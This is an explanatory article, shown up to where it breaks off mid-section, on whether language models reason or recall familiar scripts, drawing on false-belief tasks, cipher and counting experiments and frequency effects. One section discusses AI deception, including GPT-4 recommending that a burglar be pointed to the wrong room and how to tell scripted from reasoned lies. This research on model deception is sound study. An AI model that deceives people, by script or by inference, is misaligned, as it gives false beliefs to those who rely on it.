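# Frequency effects as evidence of script recall in language-model reasoning

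## What does it mean for a language model to recall a script instead of reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. People use these models to answer questions, solve mathematical problems and play games, and researchers disagree about how the models arrive at their answers. A model might work out an answer from the details of the problem, or it might match the problem to a familiar kind and give the usual answer for that kind. Both methods tend to produce the same answer to ordinary questions, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

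Two short stories can distinguish recall from reasoning when a model is asked where Sean thinks his book is. In the first, Sean puts the book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves it to a basket. When Sean returns, he thinks the book is still in the box because he didn't see her move it. The second story is the same except that Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so he thinks it is in the basket. In the well-known version of such stories, the owner looks in the old place. A model that recalls this version will answer "box" both times, while one that reasons from the details will answer "box" and then "basket".

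### The false-belief task

The first story is a false-belief task, in which a character misses a change and the test-taker must say what the character believes or will do. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 to find out when children understand that another person can be wrong. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the study's stories, compared with 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds.

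The belief has to be false for a child's prediction to show anything about how the child reasons about beliefs, a point that Bloom and German (2000) trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a child knows that the chocolate is in the basket and sees someone looking for food. The child may predict that the person will search the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the person believes.

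A test-taker can still pass false-belief stories by assuming that the main character will make a mistake, a warning that *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) repeats from research on children. The second story guards against this because the character sees the move and makes no mistake. Researchers call it a true-belief control. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, which describes a test for patients with brain damage, mixes four true-belief trials with eight false-belief trials because a rule such as "always pick the opposite box" passes the false-belief trials but fails the others. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) lists three forms of the control for language models: the owner stays in the room, the owner is away but hears about the move, or nobody moves the object.

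The story of Sean and Anna comes from Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*. They wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. Every passage mentions each container exactly twice, and the versions vary which container comes first and which comes last, so that a preference for the most recently named container cannot pass for an understanding of the story. They then gave each passage to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, up to a final sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

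log p(box) − log p(basket)

A positive value means the model favours the box. If the model uses the detail about who saw what, the value should drop when Sean watches the move. It did drop, though people's answers shifted more. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 models that anyone can download in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, and 14 showed a reliable shift.

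Getting both stories right does not show that a model represents beliefs. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a rule that some researchers think children use: whoever saw the move knows and will search correctly, and whoever did not see it does not know and will search in the wrong place. This rule involves seeing and knowing but requires no concept of belief. Because its answer changes when the relevant detail of the story changes, following it counts as reasoning here, which is a weaker standard than understanding other minds.

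### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. This is called next-word prediction, and the model answers a question by continuing the text in this way.

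Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next word across an enormous quantity of existing text, much of it from the internet. The next word that the original author wrote serves as the right answer, so no person labels the text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word a little more probable.

Post-training covers the later stages of training that shape the model's behaviour. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, conjectured that pretraining plays the greater part in forming a model's basic nature because it lasts much longer. Their conjecture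 was about the models of 2023 and may hold less well for current systems, since Keller and Eisenmann, three years later, credit some of the recent advance to new post-training methods.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The model predicts each next word from the text so far, including these steps, so writing a step down can change the answer. A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a chain of thought before answering. Such a chain does not prove that the model reasoned its way to the answer, because a model can write text that looks like a derivation and still take its answer from elsewhere. *To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026), which compares models with and without this training on questions about mental states, concludes that the reasoning models' success often comes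 from matching the answer options rather than from step-by-step deduction.

### Where the idea of a script comes from

The term "script" predates language models. Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, wanted to build programs that could understand simple stories, and found that stories leave most things out. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they proposed two kinds of knowledge to fill the gaps: scripts for everyday situations and plans for new ones. Their program SAM used scripts to understand text.

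Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* describes a script as a fixed chain of events that normally occurs in a familiar situation. The restaurant script has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. In one of Schank's stories, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The story doesn't introduce the waitress or the chef, but readers know who they are because both roles are in the script. Readers can also infer from the script that John sat down, though the story doesn't mention it.

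Two parts of Schank's account are directly relevant to language models. First, Schank holds that a general script forms when a sequence of events happens often enough, and that a person who has never been to a football game has no script for one. Second, certain words call up a script, sometimes the wrong one. A sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant contains the word "restaurant" but has nothing to do with a meal, and a system that responds to the word without checking the circumstances will start the wrong script. Similarly, a model might treat any story about a moved book as the one in which the owner didn't see it being moved.

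Schank used a bear to explain the difference between a script and a plan. A bear that has always lived in the same forest, near a nest where the bees let it take honey, gets fed by doing what it has done many times before. A bear new to the woods knows only what it likes to eat, and has to work out how to find food, get to it and take it. Schank added that a bear that retrieves a ready-made plan from memory has "cheated" by using a script. He thereby anticipated much of the present dispute, because a stored plan and a fresh one can look exactly alike from outside.

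Schank and Abelson developed the theory in *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), a book spanning psychology and artificial intelligence. Critics, including Schank himself, later objected that the theory portrayed thought as too rigid. According to EBSCO's *Script Theory*, scripts in the revised version are flexible and change continually with new experience.

For a language model, a script is a stored pattern of how a familiar kind of situation, story or problem usually goes and ends. This definition is broader than Schank's because it includes puzzles and calculations as well as social occasions. It also doesn't specify how the pattern is stored. If a model has scripts, they are spread across the weights adjusted during pretraining, rather than written down by someone as lists of scenes.

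### Script recall, verbatim memorisation and inference

Script recall means producing an answer by matching the input to a script, without working the answer out from the details given. Inference means deriving the answer from those details, so the answer changes when a relevant detail changes. Both differ from verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a particular text from its training data.

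People can remember a script, the usual pattern of a routine activity, without remembering the wording of a story about it. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) had students read stories about routine activities and then tested their memory. The students tended to mistake actions that the script implied for actions that the story had stated. When a story told some events out of order, they tended to recall them in the usual order.

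New wording is a good test for verbatim memorisation but a poor one for script recall. Trott and colleagues wrote new passages in 2022 so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. This rules out a copied answer, but the model could still be following a script, because a newly written story about Sean and a book can have exactly the same structure as many older stories. Testing for script recall requires changing a relevant detail.

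| Route to the answer | Familiar story, original words | Familiar story, new words | Relevant detail changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | Right answer | No stored answer to copy | No stored answer to copy |
| Script recall | Right answer | Right answer | Answer to the familiar story |
| Inference | Right answer | Right answer | Answer to the changed story |

The psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) used this logic in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, an early critique of claims that models understand beliefs. By analogy, he argued that a machine that has stored multiplication questions with their answers will get 5 × 5 right and fail on 213 × 261, and that a hundred easy successes should not outweigh that one failure. He also described something closer to a script, in which a model might have learned from many retellings of the standard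 story only the pattern that a character looks for an object where it isn't. To check, he asked where the character who had moved the object would look. The right answer is the new place, but a model following the pattern will name the old one.

Inference and recall, which the table separates, can both contribute to a single answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that a model may learn a procedure that works only under the usual conditions. A model that can add any pair of two-digit numbers in base 10 has not memorised every sum. But if it still carries at ten when the question specifies base 9, it has worked from the digits while recalling the usual base instead of using the one given.

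Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, measures script recall in economic games. He changes a well-known game so that the payoffs no longer favour the published result, then counts the share of a model's decisions that fit the new payoffs. A model "follows payoffs" at 70% or more and "follows script" at 30% or less, and anything between counts as mixed. The cut-offs are a convention, but a scale suits the problem better than an either-or classification.

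### Why the question matters for deception

To deceive someone on purpose is to try to give them a false belief, so a test of deception has the same problem as a test of belief. Training text contains many lies, bluffs and betrayals, in novels, histories, crime reports and accounts of card games. When a model deceives in a test, it may be working out what another party believes and how to change that, or it may be continuing a familiar plot.

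Keller and Eisenmann describe a scenario by the researcher Thilo Hagendorff in which a burglar asks where an expensive object is. GPT-4 consistently recommends pointing to a different room, while an older GPT-3 model fails at even simple deceptions. GPT-4 could have reasoned that this would mislead a burglar who doesn't know where the object is, or it could have recalled what characters do in stories. Keller and Eisenmann consider it unclear whether the improvement came from larger models, memorisation of larger datasets or newer training methods. The evidence so far shows that some models can recommend effective deceptions, but gives little indication of how they arrive at them.

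Wimmer and Perner's original study contains a question that would distinguish reasoning from recalling a script. In the story, an object is moved while its owner is away, and the owner then wants to mislead a rival about where it is. Because he wrongly believes the object is still in the old place, he will name the new place, where it really is. Following the familiar plot, in which a liar sends his rival to the wrong place, would give the old place as the answer. Children who had understood the owner's mistaken belief answered correctly 85% of the time.

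To predict when a model will deceive outside the test, we need to know whether it deceives by recalling a script or by inference, even though both kinds of lie can do the same harm to the person who believes them. If the model recalls a script, its deception should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story, and changing the setting while keeping the incentives the same might remove it. If it deceives by inference, it could do so in a situation unlike any familiar story, and adjust when the other party learns something new.

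### The proposed signature

Changing one detail of a story tests only that story. McCoy and colleagues made a more general prediction based on how language models are trained. A system that learned by predicting text should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text. In their example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It failed to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation of the same form that has no special use and seldom appears in text.

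Task frequency is how often a task, or one version of it, appears in the training text. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. A frequency gradient is a rise in accuracy, or in the rate of some behaviour, as either of these increases while difficulty stays the same. If a model's answers come from scripts, its performance should depend on how common a case is rather than how hard it is.

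Researchers disagree about whether a frequency gradient is good evidence of scripts. Ullman recommends starting from a strong presumption that a model does not reason about minds, and giving its failures more weight than its average score. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training objective does not imply simple processing in the model. They add that cognitive abilities come in degrees, so failure on an unfamiliar version of a task need not mean that the ability is missing.

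## Why would next-word prediction make common tasks and common answers easier?

The prediction of a frequency gradient comes from asking what problem a system developed to solve, then working out what habits that problem would encourage. McCoy and colleagues call this the teleological approach and illustrate it with birds. Clark's nutcrackers bury seeds and retrieve them months later, so a biologist would expect them to have a good memory for places. They do perform better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried seeds.

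A language model is trained to predict the next word, so its behavior should reflect the statistics of word sequences online. People then use the model for other tasks, such as arithmetic, where the same tendencies can interfere. McCoy and colleagues compare this with human back pain, which biologists attribute in part to walking on two legs with a body plan that evolved for four.

The approach leads to tests that there would be little reason to give a person. Someone who can decode a message by moving each letter back 13 places in the alphabet can presumably do the same with a shift of 12, whether the message is sensible or odd. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models' performance would vary with both the shift and the message. They made the argument in their 2023 preprint and again, with more models, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the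 version published in *PNAS*. "Autoregression" is a technical name for next-word prediction.

They also predicted that accuracy would sometimes rise with input probability, which is the probability of the text the model has to work on. They expected this effect to be weaker and less regular than the effects of task frequency and output probability. They expected all three effects even on tasks whose correct answer does not depend on probability.

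### Why a probable answer has an advantage

Suppose that a model has to decode an enciphered message. The input is the message and the output is the decoded sentence. The model's job is to find the output that is most probable given the input, and Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, breaks that probability into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

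P(output) is the prior, the probability of the sentence before anyone looks at the message. It is the same thing as output probability. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which is how probable this particular message would be if that sentence were the correct answer. P(input) is the same for every candidate sentence and doesn't affect their ranking. The best output is therefore the one that maximises

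P(input | output) × P(output)

A sentence's prior probability should make no difference to decoding a shift cipher. Only one sentence produces a given message under a given shift, so its likelihood is 1 and every other sentence's is 0, and any prior multiplied by 0 is 0. But a neural network estimates these likelihoods from examples, and its estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. When it gives a wrong sentence a likelihood slightly above 0, that sentence's prior affects the result.

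Some invented numbers show how much a word's prior probability can matter. Suppose the correct answer contains a rare word, and the model has learned the cipher fairly well, so it gives the correct word a likelihood of 0.9 and a similar-looking wrong word only 0.05. But suppose the wrong word's prior probability is 1,000 times higher.

| Candidate | Likelihood | Prior (relative) | Likelihood × prior | Share of the total |
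|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rare word | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | about 2% |
| Wrong, common word | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | about 98% |

The model gives the wrong answer even though the evidence in the message favours the right one by 18 to 1. If the priors were swapped, making the correct word the common one, the same imperfect knowledge of the cipher would yield the right answer with near certainty. The difference between the two cases is a frequency gradient in output probability, and it shrinks as the model learns the cipher better. If the likelihood for the wrong word fell to 0.0001, the correct word would get 90% of the probability, and if it fell to zero, the correct word would get all of it.

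McCoy and colleagues tested for this kind of error by taking ordinary sentences, replacing one word in each with an implausible word of similar spelling, and enciphering the result for the models to decode. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 wrote that names "were changed for security reasons" instead of "were chanted", and it turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". These errors are better evidence for the derivation than a drop in accuracy would be, because many things could make odd sentences harder, while the derivation also predicts which wrong answer the model will give.

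McCoy and colleagues analyse the problem that a model has to solve, and expect its behaviour to resemble that of a system that multiplies a prior by a likelihood. They don't claim that the model itself stores these quantities and multiplies them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), a group that includes McCoy, restate the approach in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They add that such an analysis can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates the ideal solution, because departures from the ideal point to behaviour that needs another explanation. The derivation gives only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how imprecise the model's likelihoods are, which the derivation doesn't specify.

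### Why practice with the task matters more than practice with the input

The prior causes the most errors when the likelihood is least reliable, which is why the model is predicted to do worse on rare tasks. If a task seldom appears in the training text, the model has seen few examples of how its inputs and outputs correspond, so its likelihoods will be noisy and it will rely more on the prior.

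In the extreme case, the input hardly constrains the answer, and the model should produce something that is probable whatever the question. GPT-4 did this with rot-10, a cipher with a shift of 10 that few people use. Asked to decode a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and a newspaper, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other answers were a motivational saying often credited to Aristotle and a garbled version of the sentence about the quick brown fox. Correcting a rot-10 answer would have taken about 68 single-letter changes on average, compared with about three for rot-13, the same cipher with a shift of 13.

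Input probability could matter for a similar reason, since a model has less experience with rare strings than with common ones. But neural networks usually generalise well to new examples that resemble old ones, so a model that has learned a task can often apply it to an input it has never seen. Generalising to a new task is harder. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected input probability to matter mainly when the model needs a fact about the specific input that it could only have learned by seeing that input before. Output probability matters more widely, because it affects the answer whenever the model is at all uncertain.

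A person's birthday is such a fact, because it can't be worked out from their name. GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the public figures whose names appeared most often online, and for 23% of those whose names appeared least often. Input probability had much less influence on tasks with a rule to apply. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones into rot-13, and input probability had no significant effect on its accuracy at reversing sentences, encoding Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

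Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison between the effects of input and output probability. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 twice returns the original text, which means encoding and decoding are the same operation. Encoding turns probable English into improbable gibberish, and decoding turns the gibberish back into English. GPT-4 was much better at decoding, scoring 51% against 21% for encoding on the most probable sentences, which suggests that the probability of the output matters more. Reversing the order of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when restoring a sentence and 86% when scrambling one.

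The three predictions are less specific to next-word prediction than the phrase "embers of autoregression" suggests. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable outputs, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on frequent tasks. We would therefore expect a gradient from many kinds of learners, and whether it implies script recall is a separate question.

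### How the experiments worked

Most of the eleven tasks in the study, such as decoding a cipher or reversing or sorting a list of words, have a simple procedure that works equally well on any example. A system that followed the procedure should do equally well on common and rare versions of a task. The tasks also had to be hard enough for the models to make mistakes, because a model that got everything right would show no effect of frequency.

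To test output probability, McCoy and colleagues needed answers that differed in probability and as little as possible in anything else. They took 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news service, as the high-probability set. For the medium set they used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and for the low set they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

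- High: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Medium: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Low: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

To test the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of the same task. One task was Pig Latin, in which a speaker moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". People disagree about words that start with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". These variants are equally simple, but some are more common online. They also invented a language called Boar Etruscan, which is Pig Latin with "-uv" in place of "-ay" and has no history of use.

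They described each task in the prompt and added an example where the instructions might be unclear, so the prompt always specified which cipher or variety of Pig Latin to use. They set the models to choose the most probable continuation at each step, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. Since many tasks involve single letters and models work on larger tokens, they also tested GPT-4's spelling on 1,000 words. It scored 99.9%, so an inability to identify letters doesn't explain its mistakes.

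### What the experiments found

These are GPT-4's accuracies in the 2023 preprint:

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output probability | Reversing a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output probability | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output probability | Forming an acronym that spells a common or a rare word | 76% | 67% |
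| Task frequency | Encoding into a common or a rare variety of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Task frequency | Encoding into Pig Latin or Boar Etruscan | 39% | 13% |
| Task frequency | Joining the first or the second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
| Task frequency | Sorting words into alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |

The gap between acronyms that spell common words and those that spell rare words is small, but the sample was large enough to make it statistically reliable. Counting gave some of the widest gaps. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

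The ciphers show the effect of task frequency most clearly, because there are 25 possible shifts and the model needs the same skill for all of them. In a large sample of web text, McCoy and colleagues found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and members of online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. It scored 82% on a shift of 1, 76% on a shift of 3 and 2% on a shift of 2. Larger shifts require more counting, but that cannot explain why a shift of 2 was so much harder than a shift of 3.

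GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which fits a frequency effect less well because rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not released, may have contained more articles about ciphers and fewer forum posts than their sample did. This is plausible, but it is also easy to attribute a mismatch between prediction and result to unknown training text.

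Alphabetical order is mentioned online about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into the reverse. Ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with scores of 82% and 80%. So GPT-4 had trouble with a reversed order only where that order was rare.

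The preprint covers two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version adds Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0, and the general pattern holds for all five models, with some exceptions. All five were better at joining first letters than second letters, and at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. Output probability significantly affected accuracy in all but two comparisons. Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether they spelled common or rare words, and Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on the ciphers regardless of the sentence.

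Gemini's result is a floor effect, meaning that the model scored too low on both versions of the task for a difference to show. Floor effects explain several of the missing gradients, but others are harder to explain this way. Llama 3 did only slightly better on Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion than on the rare calculation of the same form, and the difference was not significant. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that it had a more general method than the other models. Even so, its accuracy was highest at a shift of 13, so a model can apparently have a method that works on unfamiliar ciphers and still benefit from familiarity.

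### "Harder" does not mean "impossible"

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks and examples are harder for language models than others. They explicitly do not claim that a model cannot do the harder ones. They therefore used plain prompts, although they knew that better prompting would raise the scores. Testing two versions in the same way is enough to show whether one is harder than the other.

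They also tried chain-of-thought prompts with GPT-4 on the ciphers. Accuracy rose substantially, but task frequency and output probability still affected it. They noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did much better on their tasks. They regard this as support for their view, since the code that decodes a cipher does not predict text.

The limit protects the claim from an unfair objection, but it also makes the claim difficult to refute. By their account, any setting that produces the predicted difference supports the claim, even if a model gets everything right in other settings, so a newer model that decodes every shift perfectly would not count against it. Evidence against it would be a model that makes many mistakes whose distribution is unrelated to probability.

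### The test of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. The gradients might have disappeared in o1 because developers had optimised it to solve problems as well as to predict text, or remained because it had probably gone through a great deal of next-word prediction first. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* by repeating part of their earlier work. They left out the tasks that needed many examples because o1 was expensive to run.

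o1's accuracy still depended on output probability. On the cipher task, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It showed the same trend when decoding Pig Latin, reversing words and moving articles such as "the" back into place. It often did better than the earlier models on these tasks, especially with the articles.

In initial tests on five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair, whereas earlier models had shown wide gaps. But many of o1's scores were close to 100%, so a ceiling effect may have hidden differences in how hard it found the two versions.

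To check, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with "i", so it had to compare later letters. On these lists, it did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They also had it decode less probable sentences in rot-13 and the rare rot-12. It did equally well on both ciphers when the sentences were highly probable, but better on rot-13 when they were of medium or low probability.

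The Bayesian derivation can explain why the gap between the ciphers appeared only with the less probable sentences. If o1 had learned rot-12 less precisely than rot-13, its output would have depended more on its prior when decoding rot-12. The prior favors probable sentences, so it would make up for the imprecision when the right answer was a probable sentence but make errors more likely when it was an improbable one. A test that uses only probable sentences may therefore miss an effect of task frequency.

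McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the advantage for common tasks and answers could survive training in reasoning. o1 still generates its chain of thought word by word, and that process may favour probable text at each step, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found in a study of chain-of-thought prompting earlier that year. Or o1 may in effect select from several lines of thought, favouring those that end in a plausible answer. They could not test either idea because OpenAI did not show users the chain of thought.

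### Can the length of a chain of thought measure difficulty?

OpenAI revealed how many tokens each of o1's hidden chains contained, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure that can rise even when accuracy barely changes. o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used far more for rot-12 than for rot-13. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used nearly the same number for the common and rare versions. In the tests of output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks.

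Later research supports using token counts as a rough guide, since models write more on harder problems. In one set of puzzles, *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that typical responses ran to 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest level and 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, while GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Token counts also partly match human effort. On problems that call for finding the best explanation, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a clear correlation between the tokens GPT-OSS-120B used on an item and the time people took over it, after controlling for item length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match of this kind on tasks with made-up words.

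Length is a poor guide to difficulty when a chain is long because the model went wrong. When a model attempts the same question several times, its shorter chains tend to be better, according to *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025). For this reason, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the length of the shortest chain sufficient to reach the correct answer, ignoring anything the model writes after that. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count a coarse proxy for the amount of computation and suggests that the depth of processing behind each token may be a better one.

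The o1 comparison avoids some of these problems because it uses one model's typical token counts on two versions of the same task. o1 used more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13, which is decent evidence that the rarer version took more work but weak evidence about the kind of work. o1 may have spelled out every letter of the unfamiliar cipher and skipped that step for the familiar one, or it may have made and corrected more false starts.

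### Evidence from the models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 and the preview of o1 are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would decode a cipher. Nobody appears to have repeated either study in full on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence comes from partial tests and incidental findings, some of which fit the predictions better than others.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's best score on ciphers with a shift of 12 was 36% for natural text and 20% for random strings. In an example with a different shift, it had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o answered "ranker zlmqwe", decoding the second string correctly but turning the first into an English word. This is only one example, but it is the same kind of error that GPT-4 made with "chanted" and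 "changed".

GPT-5.1 showed a similar preference among languages. *Rashid* (2026) gave it enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French and asked it to work out what the text was. It consistently guessed that the underlying language was English. English is the most common language online, so a model that fell back on its prior would make the same guess. However, the study was not designed to vary frequency and included no matched comparison.

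Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a prior directly. They gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string hides no message, so no shift is a better answer than another, and any consistent preference must come from the model. All three models had clear preferences. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured a few small shifts, and the larger one strongly favoured a single shift. Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect this with Caesar's shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its preferences more widely and gave more weight to large shifts.

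This supports the assumption that models have a prior even on a task whose answer should depend only on the input. It gives less support to the idea that web frequency alone sets the prior, because all three models should then have leaned towards 13, the most common shift in the 2023 sample of web text, and resembled one another more. The prediction about task frequency concerns accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the models decode their preferred shifts more accurately.

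Counting shows a similar mixture. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2024, on counting lists of 3 to 15 items, and found that they failed in different ways. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters was always right about lists of ten and almost always wrong about lists of eleven, because it tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a few mid-range numbers too often, and Llama 3.1 counted too low. If a shared preference for common numbers caused these errors, one would expect the models' wrong answers to be more alike. A rough check of how often numbers occur in 50,000 documents also did not explain which numbers OLMo overused.

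Another of their findings is closer to the Bayesian account. When a model gave the wrong number, Ait Hou and colleagues could usually still recover the right one from its internal activity, with 85% to 96% accuracy, so the information was present and something later in the process overrode it. A strong prior could do that, but so could other faults in the last stages of the network. Their results also count against any simple effect of input probability, since all seven models counted random strings more accurately than common English words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, though random strings may just be easier to tell apart.

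In the largest recent study of counting, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models, including current ones, to count identical items in ever longer sequences. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count. Claude Fable 5 was reliable up to 317 items and failed soon after. In 77 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, turning it on multiplied the number of tokens by 224 but did not change the median limit. Many of the badly wrong answers were round numbers, as one would expect from the 2023 argument, since people write round numbers more often than the numbers next to them.

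Dai and Fan did not measure number frequency, however, and a preference for common answers would not explain some of the errors in their data. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave an answer exactly 100 too low. When it had to write the number in English words, half of its errors past its limit were still of this kind. A number that is 100 too low is not generally more common than the right one.

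## How is frequency measured and separated from difficulty?

Common tasks tend to be simple. People write about adding 2 and 2 far more often than about adding 67 and 58, so a model may do better on the smaller sum because it is more familiar, because it is easier, or both. To show a frequency gradient, researchers therefore have to measure both how often each version of a task occurs in the training text and how hard each version is. McCoy and colleagues mostly handled difficulty by choosing pairs of tasks that look equally simple. Other researchers started by counting occurrences in the training text.

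### Counting numbers in open training text

Most companies keep their training text private, so counting studies rely on models whose developers publish theirs. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used three models from the research group EleutherAI, which had trained them on an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile. They counted how often each whole number appeared in the Pile, and how often numbers appeared within five words of one another. Then they had the models add, multiply and convert units of time, with questions such as "What is 24 times 18?". They summarised each result as a performance gap:

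gap = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J, got 36% of multiplication problems right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common first numbers than for the least common. Ranking problems by how often the first number appeared close to the correct answer widened the gap to 90 points. On addition problems, GPT-J got 88% right, and the gap between common and rare first numbers was 17 points. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

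These gaps mix frequency with difficulty. The most common numbers below 100 probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer because both have two digits. GPT-J was still over 20 points more accurate with 24, the more common number. But the gap vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After 16 worked examples, it got every answer right. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough for the model to generalise, but say they may have counted the wrong terms. They make no causal claim and say they may not have eliminated every confounder.

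Their results do weaken one argument that GPT-3 was reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had argued that it was probably not reciting its sums, because phrases of the form "NUM1 plus NUM2" seldom occurred in its training text. This is evidence against verbatim memorisation, but if the count of a single number already predicts accuracy, the training text may still have influenced the answer even when it did not contain the exact question.

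### Why the gap appeared in larger models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, made it possible to watch such a gap develop. They trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 copies of each model along the way. The sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. For every saved copy they tested, they counted only the text that the model had seen up to that point. These are the gaps for multiplication, in percentage points, with four worked examples in the prompt:

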